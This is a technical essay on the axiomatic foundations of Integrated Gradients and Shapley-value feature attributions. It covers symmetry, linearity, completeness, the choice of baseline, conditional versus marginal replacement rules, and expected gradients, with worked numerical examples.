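Two features that change by the same total amount change at the same rate along the path, so the method satisfies symmetry. But if feature 1 goes from 0 to 1 and feature 2 goes from 0 to 1/2, the path is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$, and feature 2 changes mostly near the start. For $x_1x_2$, this path attributes 0.4 to feature 1 and 0.1 to feature 2, while IG attributes 0.25 to each.

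Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial, and they see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. But curved paths have practical uses. The method in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to choose which features to move next. The paper proves that this method satisfies symmetry. If two interchangeable features have equal values at some point on the path, they also have equal slopes there, so the method moves both or neither. The method does not satisfy linearity, because two networks and their sum will generally have three different paths.

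Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which says that changing a feature's unit or zero point, and rewriting the model to match, must not change the attributions. For example, a model that takes temperatures in Celsius should have the same attributions as its Fahrenheit version. The curved path above violates this axiom. If feature 2 is measured in half-units, it runs from 0 to 1 and the function becomes $\tfrac12 x_1x_2$. The two features are now symmetric, so the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

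The general proof also rescales every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. These features then have equal baselines and equal values. Symmetry requires them to stay equal along the path, so the path is the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Among methods that use a single monotone path, IG is therefore the only one that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.

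Affine scale invariance is hard to object to, and Baseline Shapley satisfies it as well. Baseline Shapley's attributions also stay the same under any other relabeling of a feature's values, while IG's can change. Suppose a network predicts the volume of a box with a square base, and both the side of the base and the height go from 0 to 1. If the network takes the side as its input, the volume is $x_1^2x_2$, and IG gives 2/3 to the base. If it takes the area of the base, the volume is $x_1x_2$, and IG gives the base 1/2. Baseline Shapley gives the base 1/2 both times, because it depends only on the network's outputs when each input is 0 or 1, and relabeling doesn't change those outputs. This is an advantage for features that people could reasonably record in several ways, such as income and its logarithm.

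### Axioms that separate the two methods

Choosing between the methods without assuming a single path requires an axiom that one of them violates. Demand monotonicity is such an axiom, and it favors Baseline Shapley. It requires that if the function never decreases as feature $i$ increases, then raising $x_i$ with the other features held fixed must not lower $i$'s attribution.

IG violates this even where a function is smooth. Two resistors in parallel, with resistances $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a combined resistance of $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which rises as either resistance rises. With a baseline of zero, IG attributes 1/4 to the first resistor at $(1,1)$ but only 3/16 at $(3,1)$, even though its resistance has tripled and the combined resistance has risen. Under Baseline Shapley, its attribution rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

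In cost sharing, demand monotonicity stops people from cutting their bills by ordering more. Pixels don't choose their values, so this reason for the axiom doesn't apply to them. The axiom is still somewhat useful when users compare attributions across inputs. If a lender's model never penalizes higher income, but income receives a smaller attribution for the richer of two otherwise identical applicants, readers could easily conclude that the model does penalize higher income.

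IG satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley violates this axiom when the function is the cube of a sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. It is natural to add dollar amounts, but not to add an age to an income.

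The case for proportionality is stronger when it is combined with affine scale invariance. A neuron computes a function of a weighted sum, and rescaling each feature by its weight turns that into a plain sum. Together, the two axioms require attributions in proportion to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, the feature's contribution to the weighted sum. For example, a logistic regression is a single neuron with a sigmoid. If two features add 4 and 1 to the weighted sum, raising it from 0 to 5, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.993. IG gives the features 0.395 and 0.099, a ratio of 4 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives them 0.372 and 0.121, a ratio of about 3 to 1. IG's answer seems to me a more natural description of a neuron, but the disagreement can be avoided here by explaining the sum before the sigmoid, for which both methods give 4 and 1.

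Symmetric monotonicity also singles out IG. It compares features by their attribution per unit, which is the attribution divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. If the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of $g$ in feature $j$, then $i$'s attribution per unit in $f$ must not exceed $j$'s in $g$. A feature whose value equals its baseline value must get zero attribution.

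Dummy, completeness and symmetric monotonicity together determine the attributions for $f = x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The slope of $f$ in feature 1 is $x_2^2$, the same as the slope of $g = x_2^3/3$ in feature 2. Since $g$ depends on feature 2 alone, dummy and completeness give that feature the whole output of 1/3. Symmetric monotonicity then requires feature 1 to get 1/3 in $f$ as well, and completeness leaves 2/3 for feature 2. IG gives the same attributions, while Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature. The proof by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeats this step to cover every product of powers, then approximates other smooth functions by polynomials.

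The calculation also gives a defender of Baseline Shapley a reason to reject the axiom. In $g$, the slope with respect to feature 2 takes every value from 0 to 1 as that feature rises. In $f$, if feature 1 joins last, the slope with respect to feature 1 is 1 throughout its rise. The axiom treats the two cases alike because the slopes agree at each point of the box. That is reasonable for pixels, but much less so for features that are either on or off.

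Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier published two uniqueness theorems, one based on demand monotonicity and the other on proportionality. They reduced every attribution problem to the difference between two cost-sharing problems, using only linearity and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that these two axioms are not enough. For a function of one feature, a rule that attributes $f(x') - f(x)$, which has the wrong sign, satisfies both axioms but gives the feature a negative share when the cost rises. Requiring non-decreasing positivity excludes this rule and makes the reduction valid. The table lists the results and their corrections.

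| Distinguishing premise | Other axioms | Method singled out | Where the premise is most convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Baseline Shapley | Comparing one feature's attribution across inputs |
| A single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG | Large networks, where many paths cost too much |
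| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | IG | Features that the network adds together |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy; also non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks | IG | Features with a common unit and meaningful values in between |
| Credit in proportion to exponents | Linearity, and attributions that converge when Taylor approximations do | IG | Smooth functions |

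The last row comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the exponent rule already is IG's answer for every product of powers.

No method can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality along with the other axioms in their rows, since it would have to equal both Baseline Shapley and IG. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That preference is not purely a matter of taste, since facts about the features affect which axioms make sense.

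### Doubts about additivity

Baseline Shapley and IG share some disputed axioms, of which linearity is the least secure. Game theorists use a simpler form, called additivity, that covers only plain sums of games. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. The problem is that the sum of two games often means little, because nobody plays the combined game.

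Without additivity, the axioms of completeness, symmetry and dummy allow crude rules, such as giving zero to the features that never matter and splitting the total equally among the rest. On $10x_1 + x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, this rule gives each feature 5.5. Adding additivity to these axioms gives the obvious answer, 10 and 1. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed for additive models, but object that it makes Shapley values informative only for those models. If $f$ is a product of $d$ independent features that average zero, each feature gets $f(x)/d$ whatever its value. At $(10, 0.1)$, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2, although a small change to the second feature would alter the output a hundred times as much as the same change to the first.

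This objection also applies to path methods. A plain product has no exponents above 1, so integrated gradients gives the same equal shares, and averaging over the same random baselines doesn't change that.

Linearity is easier to defend for networks than for games, because networks contain sums. The score for a label is typically a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, and an ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attribution as a forced linearization of the model, which should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

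Another objection to additivity concerns the players' preferences. In the forum discussion *What are some alternatives to Shapley values*, the person asking supposes that chance will decide whether people play game A or game B. A player who does badly in A might accept less in B in return for more in A, but additivity rules this out. The same person likens additivity to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a standard assumption about choices between gambles. This objection does not apply to pixels, which have no preferences about the payout.

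Anyone who rejects linearity loses every result in the table, because each one relies on it, either as an explicit axiom or as a consequence of using a path that doesn't depend on the function.

### Doubts about completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive. They say it matters most when people use the score as a number, as an insurer does when setting premiums. But completeness is a disadvantage for some purposes.

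Suppose one model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and savings, and another approves it if the applicant has either. Each model approves an applicant who has both. If the baseline is an applicant with neither, each model's output rises from 0 to 1, so completeness and symmetry require an attribution of 1/2 for each feature in both models. Baseline Shapley gives these attributions, and so does IG if the models compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The attributions are the same even though losing just the job or just the savings would make the first model reject the applicant and would not change the second model's decision.

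Without completeness, one can report the effect of removing each feature by itself, which is $(1, 1)$ for the first model and $(0, 0)$ for the second. These numbers don't add up to the output, but they distinguish the two models and show how each responds to losing a single feature. The usual defense of completeness is that shares need a fixed total, because otherwise nothing limits their size and it is unclear what they are shares of. That is a good argument if one wants shares. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of how one frames the attribution problem, which seems right, because it defines the task as dividing up a difference in output. But it doesn't show that dividing up the difference is the best way to explain a prediction, and this criticism applies equally to both methods.

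IG also satisfies completeness only if the network meets certain conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase meets both conditions but violates completeness. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up the slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under stronger conditions: the function is Lipschitz, and it has a gradient at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, so in practice the proof covers every path except one that runs along a kink.

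### Hidden layers and changes of coordinates

Another argument for IG concerns attribution inside a network, where the features are the activations of a hidden layer. These activations form a vector, which researchers can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. If no set of axes is special, the attribution method shouldn't depend on which one they pick. If one axis points from the baseline vector to the actual one, it should get all the credit, because nothing changes along the others.

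An example with three hidden units shows how Baseline Shapley and IG differ. Let the output be $h_1h_2h_3$, with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and activations $(1,1,1)$. Both methods give 1/3 to each unit. Suppose we keep the third axis fixed and rotate the other two by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are $u = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. The output becomes $\tfrac12(u^2 - w^2)h_3$. Only $u$ and $h_3$ differ from the baseline, and the output is 0 unless both are at their activation values. Baseline Shapley therefore gives $h_3$ 1/2 instead of 1/3, even though only the coordinates for the other two units have changed. IG still gives it 1/3.

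Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and both the line and the average gradient are the same whatever the axes. The attribution to any direction is the distance moved in that direction times the average slope in it, so it doesn't depend on the other axes.

The stronger claim is that IG is the only method that behaves this way, and it has a neat proof sketch. Start from the result that the remaining methods are averages over monotone paths. Let $s$ be the distance traveled along the straight line from the baseline, $r$ the distance away from that line, and $D$ the line's total length. Consider the function

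$$f = s\,e^{-zr^2}, \qquad z > 0,$$

which rises along the line and falls off on either side of it. On a given path, the direction of the line earns $\int e^{-zr^2}\,ds$. The output rises by $D$ in total, so the directions perpendicular to the line earn the remainder,

$$D - \int_0^D e^{-zr^2}\,ds.$$

This is zero if the path stays on the line and positive if it leaves it, since $s$ never decreases on a monotone path. Averaging over paths cannot cancel positive amounts. So if the perpendicular directions must get zero attribution, every path in the average must be the straight line.

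The calculation is sound, but it depends on two premises. The first is non-decreasing positivity, which the argument also needs because it starts from the 2017 claim about path methods. The second is that the paths stay fixed when the axes rotate. Baseline Shapley's paths run along the edges of a box, and the axes determine the box. If one turns an axis to point along the activation vector and recomputes the paths, the box shrinks to a single edge, which is the straight line, and that axis gets all the credit, as required. Baseline Shapley therefore passes the test as first stated, but it fails the stricter requirement in the three-unit example that the attribution to a direction shouldn't depend on the other axes.

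That demand is more convincing for some layers than for others. It is plausible for the running vector in a transformer, to which each layer adds its output, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates as sharply as a ReLU does. It is weaker for the units just after a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately and so makes the original axes special. It is barely convincing for most inputs, because nobody needs an explanation in terms of, say, 0.7 times an applicant's age plus 0.7 times their income, even though that mixture is a legitimate direction in the input space.

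IG's independence of coordinates holds for rotations and changes of unit, but not for nonlinear changes of coordinates. As in the example of the box with a square base, these bend IG's straight path and change the attributions.

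## What it means for a feature to be absent

A player in a cooperative game can stay out of a coalition, but a network needs a value for every feature. Treating a feature as absent therefore means replacing its value with another, and different replacements can lead to very different attributions. Three replacement rules are common. In the formulas, $x_S$ stands for the features in the coalition $S$, $\bar S$ for the other features, and $X$ for a random row of the data.

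- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. This is the rule behind Baseline Shapley.
- Marginal: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$. Absent features take their values from a random row, regardless of the features present, and $v(S)$ is the average output over all rows. This rule gives marginal Shapley, which many papers call interventional.
- Conditional: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$. The average covers only rows that agree with $x$ on every feature in $S$. This rule gives conditional Shapley, which many papers call observational.

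Under the marginal and conditional rules, the value of the empty coalition is the average output, so the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus that average.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model recommends every man and ignores all features except gender. In the data, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are good lifters. The table shows explanations of the model's output for a man who is a good lifter. The fixed baseline is a woman who is not a good lifter.

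| Rule | $v$(neither) | $v$(sex) | $v$(lifting) | $v$(both) | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every good lifter in the data is a man, so under the conditional rule the expected output rises from 0.9 to 1 when only lifting is present, and lifting gets as much credit as sex. Under the marginal rule, the applicant's sex stays random when only lifting is present, so lifting gets no credit.

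Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional Shapley coincide when the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones. If the function is also multilinear, Baseline Shapley with the average row as the baseline gives the same values, since the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. For a linear model, marginal Shapley equals Baseline Shapley with that baseline even when the features are correlated. Merrick and Taly show that, for any model, marginal Shapley is the average of the Baseline Shapley values computed with each row of the data as the baseline.

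Some methods draw each absent feature from a different row, which breaks the correlations among the absent features as well. Sundararajan and Najmi show the effect with the function $x_1x_2$ and data in which both features are 0 in half the rows and both are 1 in the other half. The average output is 1/2 when whole rows are drawn but 1/4 when features are drawn separately. The output at $(1,1)$ is 1, so the attributions must sum to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

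### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The main objection to conditional Shapley is that it can give large attributions to features the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes $f = y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $z$. In almost every row, $z$ is 1 and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare row, both features are 5. The output for that row is 25, so the attributions to the two features must sum to about 22.5.

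Only the rare row has $y = 5$ or $z = 5$, so the average output over rows with either value is 25. Conditional Shapley therefore gives the whole 22.5 to whichever feature joins first, and each feature gets 11.25 on average. Marginal Shapley gives all 22.5 to $y$. IG also gives $z$ nothing, whatever the baseline.

Conditional Shapley can also mislead readers about the direction of an effect. For example, suppose $f = 100z + y$ and the data have three equally likely rows, with $(z, y)$ equal to $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $z$ stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but $y$'s attribution falls from about 16.1 to $-7.9$. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $z = 1$ in these data, so a low $y$ is a sign of a high output.

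Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, but this one depends on which features are players in each game. If $y$ is the only player for $y^2$ and $z$ is the only player for a second model that outputs $z$, then $y$ gets 22.5 from the two models together. For their sum, $y^2 + z$, with both features as players, $y$ gets only 13.25. But if both features are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The problem arises for ensembles of decision trees if one explains each tree using only the features it contains.

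In practice, few rows agree exactly with $x$ on a continuous feature. If every value in $x$ is unique in the data, any one feature is enough to identify the row. The first feature added to the coalition then always receives the whole difference between the prediction for $x$ and the average prediction, so all features receive equal attributions, whatever the model. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only 3 of the 10 features. Conditional Shapley assigned nonzero attributions to the other 7 as well, and when they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all 10 received the same attribution. Averaging over rows that nearly agree with $x$ avoids this, but the results depend on how close a match is required.

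Users can instead fit a separate statistical model of how the features are related. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the need for such a model as a disadvantage of the conditional rule. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, each with its own conditional distribution, and an error in any of these distributions can change the explanation even though the network is the same.

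### The defense from proxies

Some researchers consider it an advantage that conditional Shapley values can give credit to features the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender bases its decisions on a stand-in for race, such as neighborhood, instead of race itself. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to race even if the model never receives it as an input.

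In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features in the model, while marginal Shapley values gave it none. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

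But the hiring example shows that conditional values can also hide discrimination. That model uses only sex, yet an auditor who saw equal credit for sex and lifting might conclude that the company cares about both. The conditional rule uses the model's outputs only on inputs that occur in the data, so if neighborhood matched race perfectly, a model that used race and one that used neighborhood could have identical conditional Shapley values. These values can therefore show that a model's outputs are associated with race, but not that the model uses race.

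### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Real characteristics can affect each other or share a cause. But anyone can change one number in the input and leave the rest alone, and the numbers are what cause the output. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to their values in $x$, as opposed to observing that they have those values. If $Y$ is the model's output, then

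$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal rule. The formula requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their software approximated these with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring the approximation closer to the conditional average were making it worse.

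They also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal Shapley came closer than conditional Shapley to the correct attribution. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments show how much the two rules can differ, but the case for the marginal rule depends on the causal argument.

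Chen and colleagues reply that the right rule depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". For example, take $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where each feature has a standard normal distribution. Marginal Shapley gives the features 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have correlation $\rho$, conditional Shapley gives them $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so both get 2.5 when $\rho = 1$.

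Their first application is a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This is expected because the marginal value in such a model measures how much the score changes when a feature moves to its average. But the test is fair for applicants who want to know which changes would affect the lender's decision.

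Their other application is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they shared credit with correlated genes that the model had ignored. A biologist in this setting wants to learn about the disease and uses the model only as a tool. Fitting an elastic net instead, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, reduced the need for conditional values.

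The distinction between model and data settles many disputes over which rule to use, but not all of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy", and an audit for discrimination may need to examine both how the model uses a feature and how that feature is associated with the output. The marginal rule also has a drawback, since it runs the network on combinations of features that may never occur together.

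### Causes in the world

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies the $do$ notation to the real features rather than to the model's inputs, so setting a feature also changes whatever it affects in the world. Suppose the model outputs $x_1$, the data contain $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often, and the input is $(1,1)$. The average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features. Marginal Shapley gives all of it to $x_1$, and conditional Shapley gives 1/4 to each feature.

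Causal Shapley values depend on which feature affects the other. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets no credit. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. An unused feature therefore gets credit if it affects the output through a feature that the model uses, but not if it is only an effect of such a feature. This rule seems to suit an auditor of redlining better than either of the others, provided the auditor knows the causal structure.

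IG uses only the network's gradients, so without some change to the method, it gives no credit to a cause that the network does not take as an input.

### Duplicated features

Conditional Shapley values also depend on which features we list. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for the case where a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose $f = A \cdot B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 in the input. If only one of them is present, the expected output is 0, so whichever is added second gets the whole output of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

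The shares change if we add a feature $C$ that always equals $B$. The output is certain once $A$ and either copy are present. $A$ completes such a pair in the 4 of 6 orders where it doesn't come first, so it gets 2/3. $B$ gets credit only in the order $A, B, C$, and $C$ only in the order $A, C, B$, so each gets 1/6. $A$'s share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though $C$ adds no information and the model may not even use it. Two auditors of the same model could therefore assign different Shapley values to a sensitive feature because one of them included a copy of it.

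*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) offers a way to avoid this by giving up symmetry. Users can give weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects, instead of weighting all orders equally. If $B$ causes $C$, then $C$ always joins after $B$ and gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues say that $A$ and $B$ then recover their original shares, but this happens only if $A$ is equally likely to come before or after $B$. If the three orders that put $B$ before $C$ are weighted equally, $A$ still gets 2/3 and $B$ gets 1/3.

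The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simpler option, in which users who know of only one cause put it first and weight the remaining orders equally. Here $B$ goes first, so $A$ gets all the credit. Three reasonable ways to use the same causal fact thus give $A$ 1/2, 2/3 or 1. This supports a broader complaint by Kumar and colleagues that the results are very sensitive to prior knowledge. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from a partial causal order that the user supplies. For causal values, the user must also state which groups of features share a hidden common cause.

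If a model does not use a copy of a feature, Baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley give the copy nothing, and adding it does not affect the other features' shares. Those shares can change if the model uses the copy. For example, the functions $A \cdot B \cdot C$ and $A \cdot B^2$ have the same output whenever $C = B$. With a baseline of zero and every feature equal to 1, Baseline Shapley and IG both give $A$ 1/3 of the first product. Rewriting it as the second raises $A$'s Baseline Shapley share to 1/2 but leaves its IG share at 1/3.

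The chain rule explains why IG's result is stable. If $g(A,B) = f(A,B,B)$, then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial B} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial B} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial C}.$$

If $B$ and $C$ also have equal baselines, they stay equal along the straight line. $B$'s IG attribution in the rewritten model is therefore the sum of the earlier attributions to $B$ and $C$, and $A$'s attribution stays the same. Baseline Shapley lacks this property because merging two features removes a player and changes the set of orders.

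When $C$ is a copy of $B$, IG's protection covers their combined attribution but not how it is divided between them. The model $A \cdot B + 100(B - C)$ has the same output as $A \cdot B$ whenever $C = B$. With a zero baseline and every feature equal to 1, IG gives 1/2 to $A$, 100.5 to $B$ and $-100$ to $C$, as does Baseline Shapley. These numbers accurately describe how the formula uses $B$ and $C$, but they are a poor guide to the model's behavior on real data. The protection also requires a linear relationship between the features. If $C$ is always the square of $B$, for example, the straight line from the baseline to the input passes through points where $C \neq B^2$.

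### Features that equal their baseline

IG and Baseline Shapley both give zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline value, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG is 0 and switching the feature on in Baseline Shapley changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, IG gives no credit to the black parts of the whale, however much the network relies on them. A baseline of another color causes the same problem for pixels of that color.

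The same article gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, and a network might correctly predict that a patient with this reading is at high risk. With a baseline of all zeros, however, blood sugar would get no credit for the prediction. Zero naturally represents absence in some data, but here it is an extreme and meaningful value.

Sometimes a user wants certain features to get zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected loan applicant a baseline that matches the applicant's age and other unchangeable features, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change. Merrick and Taly treat every baseline as part of the user's question. To explain why a student's essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays.

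They apply this idea to a borrower whom a model rejected as likely to default. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of about 0.00. Compared only with accepted applications, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Each set is correct for its comparison, but the comparison with accepted applications is more useful to someone who wants to know why the lender rejected the borrower.

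Choosing a baseline is often harder for images. The 2020 article on baselines considers several options, all with drawbacks. The valid image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy of the input looks to a human like missing information, but using it as the baseline gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbors. In an image of random noise, some pixels will match the input by chance.

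Requiring the network's output to be near zero at the baseline can also leave several baselines to choose from. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Because of completeness, all three baselines give the same attribution when there is only one feature. With two features, the choice can matter. The product $x_1x_2$ is zero at both $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, but these baselines gave different attributions in the earlier example.

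### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients avoids the choice of a single baseline by averaging IG over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random training example and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Because the formula is a single average, each sample needs only one baseline and one gradient, instead of a full path for every baseline. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines.

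Expected gradients averages IG over a distribution of baselines, and marginal Shapley averages Baseline Shapley over the same distribution. The two averages therefore agree on any function for which IG and Baseline Shapley agree at every baseline.

A single black pixel shows how averaging over baselines helps. Suppose the network's score is 0.9 when the pixel is black and 0.3 when it is white. IG gives the pixel 0 with a black baseline and 0.6 with a white one. If the two baselines are equally likely, expected gradients gives it 0.3, which is the score of 0.9 minus the average baseline score of 0.6.

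Using synthetic data with correlated features, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients did better than IG on 17 of 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the most important features. Most of the gains were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67, and the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 17 independent wins would be.

Averaging attributions over baselines can also hide important features. Merrick and Taly used marginal Shapley to explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the baselines. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects nearly canceled. The same can happen with expected gradients. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread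 of attributions, or grouping baselines that give similar results and reporting an average for each group.

Small samples of baselines can also be unreliable. With 100 random baselines, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from $-36$ to 15, compared with 0.0 to 5.1 for the full test set.

Attributions also depend on the distribution from which baselines are drawn. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of whether an adult with no capital gains has a high income. When they drew baseline values uniformly from the full possible range, capital gains received an attribution of $-0.79$, far larger in magnitude than that of any other feature. More than 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but almost every uniformly drawn baseline has some. For images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes expected gradients for often giving too much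 credit to irrelevant background. This is probably because the backgrounds of different photographs rarely match, so background pixels nearly always differ from their baselines.

Expected gradients still gives an unused feature zero, but it can give different shares to two features that the model treats identically. If $f = x_1 + x_2$ and both features equal 2, each feature's share is its value minus its average. With averages of 1.9 and 1.1, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Marginal Shapley gives the same result, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with it, since the more unusual value does more to explain why the output is above average.

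### Recent work on choosing baselines

The choice of baseline remains an open problem. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, and lists the main remedies: averaging over baselines, constructing sets of baselines, and weighting candidate baselines.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the effect of the baseline on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using the image classifier ResNet18. Its score, DiffID, is higher when the network's confidence rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. A path that adds coarse structure before fine detail scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the same three baselines.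 By this measure, at least, changing the path made the baseline much less important.

Tests that remove pixels also have a baseline problem, because they must replace those pixels with something. The 2020 article on baselines removed top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measured how much the network's output fell. It did not name a best baseline. Training images and uniform noise were among the best for IG, but a blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

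Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose that the baseline for a two-class network should lie on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of 1/2. The baseline should also resemble the training data and be as close as possible to the input. Their algorithm starts from an example and repeatedly steps toward random examples of the less likely class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 1/2. They tested it on synthetic data, including simulated brain images. In their examples, the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while a distant one gave both positive and negative ones because the path could cross the boundary more than once.

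A linear model shows a weakness of this rule. The shortest path from the boundary to the input follows the direction of the coefficients, so $x_i - x'_i$ is proportional to $b_i$, and IG's attribution to feature $i$ is proportional to $b_i^2$. With coefficients of 3 and 1, the first feature gets 90% of the credit for every input, even if one applicant qualifies because of the first feature and another because of the second. All the attributions are positive, but they mostly reflect the model's coefficients rather than the particular input. The nearest point also depends on the units of each feature, so the procedure as a whole violates affine scale invariance.

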